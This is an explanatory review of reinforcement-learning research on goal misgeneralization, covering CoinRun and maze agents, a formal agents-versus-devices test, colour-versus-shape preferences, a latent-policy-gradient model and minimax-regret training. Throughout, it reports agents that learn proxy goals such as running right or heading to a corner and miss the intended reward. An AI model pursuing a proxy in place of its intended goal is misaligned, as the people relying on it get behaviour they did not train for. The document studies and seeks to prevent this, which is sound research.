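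These results seem to contradict those of Hilton and colleagues, whose attributions showed coins raising the critic's estimate, but the two studies used different agents. Hilton and colleagues trained a network with five convolutional layers for about two billion steps on the original CoinRun, which displays the character's speed in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues trained a deeper network for a tenth as many steps on the Procgen version, which doesn't. These differences could matter, but they probably don't explain everything. The network that Hilton and colleagues published also ignored the coin and went to the end when Langosco's team ran it on levels with a moved coin, though those levels lacked the speed display, so the coin's position wasn't the only change from training. Langosco's team made attribution maps, which show how sensitive the critic's estimate is to each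 pixel. The end wall stood out consistently and the coin occasionally, and Koch and colleagues concluded that the coin might still matter somewhat.

A better explanation is that attribution and removal answer different questions. Attribution divides the critic's estimate among the things on the screen, while removal measures how the estimate changes if one of them disappears and everything else stays. The answers can differ when two things carry the same information, as a coin and an end wall do in ordinary CoinRun levels. Let c be 1 if the network detects a coin and 0 otherwise, let w be the same for the end wall, and suppose that the critic computes

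F(c, w) = min(c + w, 1).

The coin or the wall alone is enough to give F its full value of 1. Integrated gradients, the method Hilton and colleagues used, raises c and w together from 0 to 1. F rises equally with each until both reach 0.5 and then stays flat, so the coin and the wall each get an attribution of 0.5. But F(0, 1) is also 1, so removing the coin has no effect despite its positive attribution.

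Hilton and colleagues' example of this correlation doesn't reconcile the studies by itself. The critic in their example adds either 1 or 3 percentage points to its estimate for the coin, so removing the coin would lower the estimate. But adding 0 for the coin and 2 for the wall would fit the training levels equally well, and Langosco and colleagues' critic may have learned something close to that.

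If the critic responds to the coin and the wall interchangeably, a coin far from any wall should raise its estimate. Langosco's team applied Hilton and colleagues' tools to levels with moved coins and found that the coins generally received no positive attribution, and that no single feature detected coins regardless of their surroundings. This suggests that the network's response to coins depended on context. Consistent with this, the background shape that Hilton's network responded to as if it were a coin was next to a wall. However, the tools list only the features with the most influence on the critic, so a coin feature with little influence could exist unlisted. Researchers could settle the question by showing one network all four combinations of coin and wall and measuring attribution and the effect of removal for each.

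### A formal test for goal-seeking

Langosco and colleagues wanted their definition to exclude agents that merely act at random, so they needed a test of whether behaviour is directed at a goal. They adapted one from Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions in an episode. Either the system is an "agent" that acts to achieve some goal R, or it is a "device" d, a fixed table that gives an action for each immediate observation. Both may make random errors at a rate ε. The probability of the trajectory under each explanation is

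p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η(R) ∫₀¹ p_ε(τ | R) dε

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d η(d) ∫₀¹ p_ε(τ | d) dε,

where η is the prior probability of each goal or device and the integrals average over all error rates. If both explanations are equally likely at the outset, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev). A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test trajectories are, on average, likelier under the agent explanation and it earns low reward.

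The researchers set up the test in a 20 × 20 grid with four kinds of path:

- The goal is where it was in training, and the path leads there.
- The goal has moved, but the path leads to its old position, as in the corner-cheese experiment.
- The system has memorized one route and starts somewhere else. It moves at random for 50 steps, unless it happens to come across the route and follows it.
- The goal has moved, and the path leads to its new position.

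The second and third usually both miss the reward, and the test has to distinguish them. The candidate goals were every accessible square and the current position of the intended goal. There were at most 401 candidates, all equally likely.

An example shows how the test weighs simplicity. Suppose the system runs straight to the right until it reaches the wall. Ignoring errors, the agent explanation gives this behavior a probability of about 1/401, because it requires one particular goal out of 401. The device explanation requires at most two particular table entries, one for the first step and one for the rest. With four possible moves, a randomly chosen table has both with probability 1/16. The test therefore favors the device explanation by about 25 to 1.

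Now suppose that the system takes the single shortest route through a winding maze, 40 steps long. The agent explanation still needs to specify only one goal. A device must respond the same way whenever it sees the same thing, so if the route turns up at some walls and down at others, the device explanation has to count many of the turns as errors. A dozen errors push its probability below one in a trillion, which makes the agent explanation far more probable.

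Langosco and colleagues consider the calculation impractical at scale. It requires finding the best policy for every candidate goal. A computer can do this quickly on a small grid, but training a single CoinRun agent took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, so training one for each of 401 candidate goals would take about 12,000 hours. A table of responses to every possible 64 × 64 colour image is also infeasible. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues also tested their method only in small gridworlds. The definition also never specifies how low the reward must be, which is why *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls it semi-formal.

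### A goal or a habit of moving right?

Nobody has run the formal test on Procgen agents, so a sceptic can object that these experiments don't show that the agents have goals. Perhaps the CoinRun agent just moves right and jumps when something is in the way. The evidence gives this objection some support. A policy that moves right regardless of what is on the screen collects nearly as many coins as the trained agent, and the actor keeps running when the end wall no longer stops it. The formal test even classifies a straight run to the right in an open grid as the behaviour of a device.

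These papers use "goal" in a weaker sense than the everyday one. Koch and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system has a goal if describing it that way helps to predict what it does. The agent doesn't need to represent the goal internally, and Shah and colleagues likewise require neither a representation nor a desire. On this view, the same system can be described as having a habit or a goal. Orseau and colleagues use the thermostat as a borderline case, because "switch on the heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. By contrast, the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the current board, yet "it tries to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

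We can then judge the two descriptions by what they predict. In CoinRun, "moves right" predicts the agent's direction but not the timing of the jumps that get it past enemies and saws. Armstrong and colleagues counted coins rather than arrivals at the end wall, so their figures don't show how much that timing helps. The corner-cheese experiment answers the objection better, because "goes to the top right corner" predicts what the agents did and no simple habit does. They reached the corner through mazes they had never seen, going left or down where the walls required it. A mouse with a habit of moving up and right would have got stuck in the first dead end.

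It is harder to say exactly which goal an agent has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the CoinRun agent as navigating to the coin's original location, Koch and colleagues describe it as going to the end of the level, and the permeable wall suggests that it just goes right. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that this problem is general. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger. The paper concludes that measures of goal-directedness aren't objective and show only how well a chosen model fits the system. Langosco and colleagues can accept much of this, because their test already depends on which goals and devices the observer lists.

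Experiments can still rule out some candidate goals. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes judging what an agent intends by changing the environment and checking whether the agent adapts. An agent trained with coins in many places changes its route when the coin moves, so it intends to get the coin. The standard agent doesn't, which rules out getting the coin as its goal. The permeable wall helps separate the remaining candidates. In training the coin was always at that wall, so an agent aiming for the end of the level or the coin's old position should have stopped there. The standard agent kept running, which favours "go right" as its goal. This evidence is not decisive, because nothing in training had taught the agent to stop.

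## Why does an agent learn one proxy goal and not another?

In CoinRun, seeking the coin and going right earned the same reward during training, and the agents learned to go right. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goal is easier. A proxy goal may be easier because it depends on image features that are simpler or that the network's design favours, or because it gives feedback more often than the intended goal. This explanation is plausible, but it is of little use for prediction until researchers can tell beforehand which goals a given network will learn more easily. They have tried to do this for two visual cues, colour and shape, and their answer has changed a good deal since the first experiment.

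### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a version of Procgen's Maze where the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead, also in random places, so position couldn't favour either object as it had in the corner-cheese experiment. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases, not counting those in which the red line blocked the only route to it. The researchers concluded that the agent had generalized by colour rather than shape. They report that the behaviour was consistent across several training seeds, which fix a network's random starting weights and the levels it trains on.

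When Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tried to reproduce this result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, they found that the line or the gem was often missing from the images the agent received. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and then shrinks it to 64 × 64 for the agent, so each cell in a maze 25 cells wide is two or three pixels across. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line completely about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. Objects that remained were one to four coloured pixels each.

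For a rough estimate of how much this matters, suppose that the two objects vanish independently, that an agent goes to the only object it can see, and that it is equally likely to reach either one first if it sees neither. It then sees both objects in 40% of mazes, only the gem in 40%, only the line in 10% and neither in 10%. An agent with no preference would reach the gem first 65% of the time, and one that always preferred the gem would do so 85% of the time. The observed 89% is slightly above that maximum, so the assumptions can't be quite right, but the preference for the gem was probably real. However, the agent was choosing between two specks, and a speck of four pixels has a clear colour but hardly any shape.

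### One colour channel at a time

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version with 5 × 5 mazes, no dead ends, objects large enough to show their shapes, and pure colours. Training one agent took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000. In most experiments they trained 100 agents with different seeds and tested each on the same 1,000 held-out levels. Trained agents needed about four steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random play. An agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so choosing an object in 80% of levels counts as a full preference for it.

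Most agents again chose the gem when the choice was between a red line and a yellow gem, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many of the same agents chose the line. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain this, because neither line is yellow.

Their explanation starts from how a computer stores an image, as three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is (255, 255, 0), with full red, full green and no blue. Pure red is (255, 0, 0), pure green is (0, 255, 0) and a black background is (0, 0, 0). In training, an agent can therefore find the yellow line using the red channel alone or the green channel alone, and the reward is the same either way.

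When a green line and a yellow gem appear on a black background, an agent that relies on the red channel can't detect the line, so it goes to the gem. An agent that relies on the green channel detects two bright objects and goes to the line, which looks exactly as the goal did in training. If the line is red instead, the two agents swap choices. They differ only in the channel they use, but an observer who ran only one of these tests would say that one agent follows colour and the other follows shape.

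Shape still matters in this explanation, because an agent that ignored shape would have no reason to prefer the line when both objects are equally bright in its channel.

Procgen's Maze has nine background textures whose colours are unevenly spread over the three colour channels, which makes objects easier to detect in some channels than in others. After the researchers retrained 100 agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike.

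They also checked whether the channel an agent relies on predicts its choice between the original objects. For each of these 100 agents, they measured how often it chose a green line over a red one, which indicates its channel, and used this to predict how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line. The regression had an R² of 0.56, so the channel accounts for a little over half of the variation between agents. Each percentage comes from 1,000 levels and has a standard error below two points, so sampling noise can't explain most of the remaining variation.

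Some individual agents don't fit the channel account. Agent-8894, named after its training seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about lines themselves. Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the account. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on black, which is visible only in the red channel, and then offered them a yellow line and a red gem. Both objects are equally bright in that channel, so the agents should have chosen the line. Roughly half pursued the gem, and the researchers say they can't explain why.

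### Same training, different seed

The choice of channel was arbitrary, and the training seed alone could change it. A companion post, *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning*, shows two of the agents trained on textured backgrounds, which differ only in their seed. Both navigate well, but Agent-3016 goes to the green line and Agent-3472 goes to the yellow gem. The seed sets both the starting weights and the training levels, so it is unclear which of them caused the difference.

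To look for rarer behaviour, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and gave each agent eleven choices. Two agents seemed to ignore the blue channel, since they didn't prefer the white line to a yellow one. Another did worse than random play when both lines had a single-channel colour. Only Agent-439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

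The researchers put the rate of such outliers at about one in 500. This estimate is loose because it rests on a single case, and the 95% interval runs from about one in 20,000 to one in 90. They also used several tools to search the results for anything unusual, and such a search will always turn up a few odd agents. One agent's apparent preference for cyan over yellow, yellow over purple and purple over cyan was almost certainly noise, because all of its preferences were between 45% and 50%.

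### More objects and earlier goals

The two maze studies compared lines with gems. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used a wider range of objects and asked how an agent's earlier training affects its later goals. Their 8 × 8 mazes contained a black, red or blue goal object shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring. They trained one agent on each of the twelve combinations for 3 million steps, then copied every agent eight times and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black objects. This produced 108 agents, and further training sequences that included an unrewarded "distractor" object brought the total to 298.

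The tests also included one colour and two shapes that had never been part of a goal, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Training had rewarded the agents for reaching one particular object, so it did not require them to have consistent preferences between the others.

Brown and Young used Elo scores, the rating system from chess, to check whether each agent's preferences were consistent. Each object gets one score per agent, and the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent will choose one object over the other. If an agent picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it should pick A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly coherent,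 even for objects they had never trained on.

On average, shape influenced these preferences more than colour did, but features differed widely. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which is also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of all the colours and shapes used as goals.

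Agents also kept earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage mostly increased the value of that feature and taught the agent much less about the new one. For instance, training on a red cross after a red diamond mostly increased the value of red. This persistence is perhaps unsurprising, because when the second stage has no distractor, the old goal never appears and the agent loses nothing by continuing to value it.

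### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young also built a small model that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals. Their method, latent policy gradients, simulates training an agent with ten adjustable numbers instead of the real network's 4.8 million weights.

The model describes each object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and zeros elsewhere. The ten adjustable numbers form a vector w, and the value of an object is

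v = φ · Sw,

where S is a 10 × 10 matrix that controls how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. The value determines behaviour. If only the goal is present, the imaginary agent reaches it with probability

p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ).

With two objects a and b, the agent chooses a with probability eᵛᵃ / (eᵛᵃ + eᵛᵇ + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

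Training on a goal means adjusting w in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases

J = p + τ·h(p), with h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The term p rewards reaching the goal. The entropy h(p), weighted by τ, is largest when p is one half, so it stops the imaginary agent from becoming perfectly reliable. If the sequence has a second stage, the simulation continues from the w that the first stage produced. An outer loop then adjusts S, τ and one common starting value for w until the predicted choices match those of the real agents as closely as possible. All 298 agents share these 57 fitted numbers.

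With no distractor, the gradient of J is

(1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ.

It reaches zero when v = 1/τ, so training raises the goal's value to 1/τ and then stops. The fitted τ is 0.698, which gives a final value of 1.43 and an 81% chance of reaching the goal. Write K for SSᵀ. If the goal starts with value v, training changes the values of the separate features by

(1/τ − v) · Kφ / (φ · Kφ).

The effects of earlier training follow from this formula. If the goal already has some value, less remains to be learned, so the features share a smaller increase. The table applies the formula to the published K, with all values starting at zero for simplicity.

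| Feature | Red cross only | Red diamond only | Red diamond, then red cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Cross | 0.97 | −0.20 | 0.36 |
| Diamond | −0.05 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

After training on the red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.60 because it is red. The second stage needs to add only 0.83, so "cross" ends at 0.36 instead of 0.97. "Diamond" keeps nearly all its value. In the reverse order, "cross" would end at 0.82. The real agents behaved in much the same way.

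Brown and Young measured the fit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between observed and predicted choices, which is zero for a perfect prediction. They also tested versions of the model with some parts removed.

| Model | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
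| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| No effect of one feature on another | 0.177 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

A model that adds up separately fitted feature values for each agent can't get the loss below 0.125, so the full model covers about nine tenths of the distance from blind guessing to that limit. The middle column is more impressive because the fitting used no agent with a second stage. The version that uses only the last stage scores poorly, which confirms that earlier training matters. The evidence that order matters is weaker. Ignoring order raises the loss from 0.151 to 0.153, and that difference is smaller than the cross-validation standard error of about 0.003. The researchers saw order effects mainly when the two goals shared a feature, and they suspect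 that the model doesn't yet capture these effects fully.

The model's task is also easier than the figures suggest, because some of its success comes from predicting how often an agent reaches either object. It predicts the preferred object in 88% of clear cases, but excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowers this to 79%.

### What happened to "colour over shape"

| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
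|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 64 × 64 | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 |
| Width of a maze cell | As little as 2–3 pixels | About 13 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Training goals | Yellow line | Yellow, red or white line | 12 objects |
| Networks | Several seeds | 100 or 512 per condition | One per training sequence |
| Usual preference | Yellow gem over red line | Depends on the line's colour and the seed | Shape on average, but red over diamond |

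These experiments differ in so many ways that they don't contradict each other. Agents chose by colour when the objects were specks, and mostly by shape when the objects were large and included a conspicuous cross. No general ranking of colour and shape fits all three studies, or even all the objects in the last one, where blue and red guided preferences more strongly than diamonds did. The fitted K, which measures how strongly each feature guides preferences, was 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings and pluses, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black.

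Brown and Young say that the advantage of shape agrees with earlier work on the biases of convolutional networks, but I found only limited support in that work. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks matched unfamiliar objects by shape more than by colour. However, these networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the researchers attribute the bias partly to those labels. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), the networks learned category names that depended only on shape, so a shape bias was to be expected. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested networks on photographic negatives, which keep the shapes but change the colours. Networks that were equally accurate on normal images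 could differ greatly on negatives, so the researchers concluded that a shape bias isn't built in.

A fairer test makes both cues equally useful. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on pictures in which colour and shape both predicted the correct label perfectly. Colour was much easier to decode from the trained networks than shape, and when shape competed with texture, shape was easier. The order was the same when features were decoded from untrained networks with a linear probe. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) also found that networks rely more on simple cues such as colour than on complex ones such as orientation, even when both are equally available.

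This gives "easier to learn" a meaning that researchers can measure before training. The rule that best fits the three maze studies is that agents rely on whichever cue their network can most easily extract from the images in that study. Shrinking a line to two pixels destroys its shape but not its colour, and painting an object the colour of the walls makes its colour a poor cue. None of the maze studies probed untrained networks, so the rule remains a hypothesis. Researchers could test it on the 100 yellow-line agents by probing each network at its starting weights to see whether the red or the green channel was easier to read, and whether this predicts the channel that the agent later relied on.

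### Can one network represent a training method?

One trained network is enough to prove that a training method can produce a certain goal, but not to show how often it does. If a method produces each of two preferences half the time, three networks will all learn the same one a quarter of the time. Even if ten out of ten networks learn the same preference, as many as a quarter of retrained networks could still learn the other, at 95% confidence.

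Seeds that agree on one test can also disagree on another. Most agents trained on the yellow line chose the gem over a red line, so a few seeds would have looked consistent, as they did to Langosco and colleagues. But the same networks differed from one another when tested with a green line.

Other kinds of network also vary from seed to seed. Ritter and colleagues trained 15 networks that differed only in their seed and had nearly identical accuracy. On one set of test images, the networks matched objects by shape 63% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and a network's shape bias had no significant relationship with its accuracy. The variation can be far larger, as in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), where the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that small changes to the input won't change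 the network's answer differed by up to 83 percentage points among ten seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that such variation means more evidence is needed to claim that one method beats another when each is represented by a single model.

Brown and Young trained each sequence with only one seed. They argue that the many related sequences serve a similar purpose to extra seeds, since each colour and shape appears in several of them. They are partly right, because one unusual network has less effect on an average over many agents. But the 96 two-stage agents without distractors are copies of just twelve original networks, and an unusual preference in one of those could pass to all eight of its copies. Among the one-stage agents, the result for crosses is based on three networks, and only one agent trained on a blue diamond and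 then a red cross.

The seed also limits how accurate their model can become. The model makes one prediction for each training sequence, but repeating a sequence with a different seed may lead to different preferences. Repeating a few of the sequences twenty times each would show how much of the remaining error comes from the model and how much from chance.

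## How many distinguishing levels does an agent need to learn the intended goal?

Training can correct a proxy goal only in distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy earns less than pursuing the intended goal. Standard CoinRun has no such levels, but a more realistic training set would probably contain a few. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how many are enough. When they sampled training levels at random, agents needed about 10% distinguishing levels in two games and 1% in a third. When they instead used a method that picked the levels where the agent fell furthest short of what was possible, 0.001% could be enough.

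### Levels that separate two goals

Suppose a mouse in a maze gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. If the cheese is in that corner, every shortest route to the corner is also a shortest route to the cheese. If the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse can go to the corner, stay there and earn nothing.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define two kinds of level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. A level is distinguishing with margin m if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than m short of the best possible return under the intended goal. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β in the test, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. Goal misgeneralization is a particular concern when α is close to 0 and β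 is close to 1.

### Average return and worst-case regret

Ordinary training maximizes the average return over the training levels only approximately. Let ε be the amount by which it may fall short of the maximum, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The first theorem is that if α is no larger than ε, some policy comes within ε of the best training return but pursues the proxy goal perfectly in the test. Its test return under the intended goal is more than βm below the best possible.

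The proof constructs such a policy, which pursues the proxy in every level and, in each distinguishing level, does so in a way that loses more than m. By definition, the policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels. It loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, and so at most ε. In the test, it loses more than m in a share β of the levels.

For example, suppose 1% of the training mazes have the cheese away from the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns 0.99 on average. A mouse that looks for the cheese, but fails to find it 2% of the time wherever it is, earns 0.98. The first mouse has the higher training return, but in a test where the cheese is never in the corner, it would earn 0 and the second would still earn 0.98.

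The theorem shows that a policy with the wrong goal can pass as a good one, but it doesn't predict whether a network will learn that policy. It also doesn't imply that every α above ε is enough. If pursuing the proxy lowers the return by only 0.1 in each distinguishing level, and 10% of training levels are distinguishing, the average training return falls by just 0.01.

The second theorem concerns a different training objective. The regret of a policy π on a level c is the difference between the best possible return there and the return that π earns:

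regret(π, c) = max over π′ of R(π′, c) − R(π, c).

In minimax regret training, an adversary chooses the mix of levels on which the policy's average regret is highest, and training tries to minimize that regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best return on any test distribution over the same set of levels. The share α doesn't appear in this result, because the adversary can choose a rare level as often as a common one.

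An agent that sees the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. Regret is the shortfall from the best return, so a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero falls short by at most ε on average on every mix of levels, including the test distribution. In the example, the mouse that always goes to the corner has a worst-case regret of 1, however rare the other mazes are, while the mouse that sometimes fails to find the cheese has a worst-case regret of 0.02.

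The adversary maximizes regret instead of minimizing return, which keeps it from favoring unsolvable mazes. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that minimized return, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the mazes it stored. No agent can learn anything from such mazes, and they have zero regret because the best possible return is also zero.

The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose two levels look identical, but the goal is to the left in one and to the right in the other. An agent that guesses has an average regret of 0.5 and can't do better in both. An adversary will keep choosing these two levels, even if the agent has a regret of 0.3 in a third level that it could learn to play perfectly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed that learning does stall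 this way, and introduced an algorithm, ReMiDi, that keeps improving in the remaining levels. This limitation would apply to CoinRun, where the coin can be off the screen.

### Three gridworlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in simplified versions of the games that Langosco and colleagues used. Each maze is 13 by 13 cells, and the agent sees all of it.

| | Cheese in the Corner | Cheese on a Dish | Keys and Chests |
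|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Reach the cheese | Reach the cheese | Open chests |
| Proxy goal | Reach the top left corner | Reach the dish | Collect keys |
| Non-distinguishing levels | Cheese in the corner | Cheese on the dish | 3 keys, 10 chests |
| Distinguishing levels | Cheese in a random place | Cheese and dish in separate random places | 10 keys, 3 chests |
| Share needed with random sampling | About 10% | About 1% | About 10% |

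The sorting is approximate, especially in Keys and Chests, where collecting surplus keys doesn't disadvantage the agent if they lie on the way to the chests.

The agents trained with PPO for 200 million time steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests. The researchers varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, and also trained some agents without distinguishing levels and others only on them. They tested every agent on distinguishing levels. When the share of distinguishing levels in training was below the value in the table, agents trained on randomly sampled levels earned low rewards. These agents still reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use, which shows that they had kept their skills but learned the wrong goal.

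These shares correspond to many levels. With the published settings, an agent in Cheese in the Corner plays roughly 1.6 million mazes during training if each copy of the game gets a new maze at every update. At a share of 1%, about 16,000 of those mazes have the cheese in a random place, and the agent still learned to go to the corner.

Training for longer can lower the share of distinguishing levels an agent needs, as expected from the first theorem if longer training reduces ε. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained on 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped going to the dish after 200 million steps. At lower shares, the improvement levelled off, and even 1.5 billion steps of random sampling didn't match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

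### Why CoinRun's 2% doesn't carry over

Abdel Sadek and colleagues say the earlier CoinRun result shows that 2% is enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. This slightly overstates the result, since failures became much rarer but didn't disappear. The two studies' figures also aren't on the same scale, because the CoinRun study counted failures and the gridworld study measured average return.

A policy that simply moves right can still pick up a randomly placed coin. In the tests by Armstrong and colleagues, such a policy did so in more than half of the levels. If the same held for the training levels, and 2% of them had randomly placed coins, the policy would lose reward in fewer than 1% of levels.

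The amount of reward lost to each mistake also matters. A mouse that goes to the wrong place in either cheese game loses the whole reward, but an agent that detours for surplus keys usually loses much less, because the detour only delays the next chest. This may help explain why Keys and Chests needs a larger share of distinguishing levels than Cheese on a Dish, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Cheese in the Corner also needs about 10%.

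The threshold also depends on how easily the network can detect the proxy. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input marks the dish's position in six channels and the cheese's in one. The researchers added the extra channels to make the dish easier to learn. With one channel for each, agents trained by random sampling were fairly robust even at small values of α. The 1% threshold in the table is therefore partly a result of this choice, and a different number of channels would have given a different threshold with the same mazes.

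Finally, α doesn't measure how much the distinguishing levels differ from the usual ones. When Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each CoinRun level, it then collected coins anywhere in the level. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with the cheese in or near a corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region that could contain the cheese was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues added mazes with the cheese near the corner to a training set with the cheese in the corner, and agents trained by random sampling did badly however large the region was.

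### Choosing levels by estimated regret

No program can search every possible level for the one with the highest regret, so these methods keep a stock of promising levels. Prioritized level replay (PLR), in the version that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, alternates between two kinds of round. In one, it generates new levels, has the agent play them without learning, and stores the levels with the highest estimated regret, up to 4,096 of them. In the other, it trains the agent on stored levels, favouring those with the highest estimates, and then updates the estimates. A second method, ACCEL, also makes a dozen small random changes to levels the agent has just trained on, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and stores the altered levels if their estimated regret is high.

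To see how this amplifies rare levels, suppose that 1% of new mazes have the cheese away from the corner and that the mouse always goes to the corner. A batch of 256 new mazes then contains two or three distinguishing ones. The mouse's regret is close to 1 in those and close to 0 in the rest, so after 100 batches the stock contains about 250 distinguishing mazes, and the program picks them first without needing a description of the proxy goal. ACCEL also adds altered copies of them. Once the mouse has learned to find the cheese, its regret in these mazes falls and other levels move up the list.

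In the experiments, the regret-based methods trained agents on distinguishing levels far more often than random sampling would have, with one exception in Keys and Chests. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them produced agents that went to the cheese when the share of distinguishing levels was 1%. ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret was the most robust combination, working well in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

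Neither PLR nor the main version of ACCEL could help when α was zero, because neither could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. ACCEL worked even at zero when the researchers let it move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, but the editing rule then supplied the distinguishing levels.

The comparison with random sampling slightly favors the regret-based methods, because it counts only the steps on which the agent learned. These methods also play levels just to score them, and in the two cheese games they took 80 minutes per run, compared with 40 for random sampling. The longer runs in Cheese on a Dish suggest that the extra play doesn't explain the advantage there, but the researchers didn't repeat this check in the other two games.

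### When the regret estimates are wrong

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return for each level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could compute this because their mazes are small. For Keys and Chests, their program compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. Computing the best return isn't feasible in most games, so they also tested a method that works in any game, which estimates regret as the highest return the agent has earned on that level minus its current average return.

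With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than random sampling in Keys and Chests. A made-up example that ignores discounting shows how this can happen. In both kinds of level, the agent can open at most three chests.

| | Most chests possible | Most ever opened | Current average | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 3 | 3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

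The second level would teach the agent far more, but the program picks the first. An agent is unlikely to open three scarce chests by luck, so the program can't measure how much better the agent could have done. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL suffered more than PLR because it is more flexible. ACCEL can fill its stock with variations of a level it has scored wrongly.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, criticize estimates of this kind for the same reason: they need at least one very successful attempt, which is unlikely in the hardest levels. Their alternative uses the critic's predictions. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.3 at the start of a level and 0.8 after the agent picks up a key. If the critic is right and the game is deterministic, a better policy could have earned at least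 0.8, so the agent's regret is at least 0.5. This holds even if the agent then wanders off and never finishes the level. The full method averages such comparisons over the episode.

Mead and colleagues tested this in mazes where a locked door blocks the only route to the goal in a small fraction of random levels. PLR with the older estimates did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key. With the new estimate, it outperformed every other existing method they tried. Their own level generator, DEGen, builds each maze while the agent explores it. It did better still, particularly in larger mazes, but training took about four times as long.

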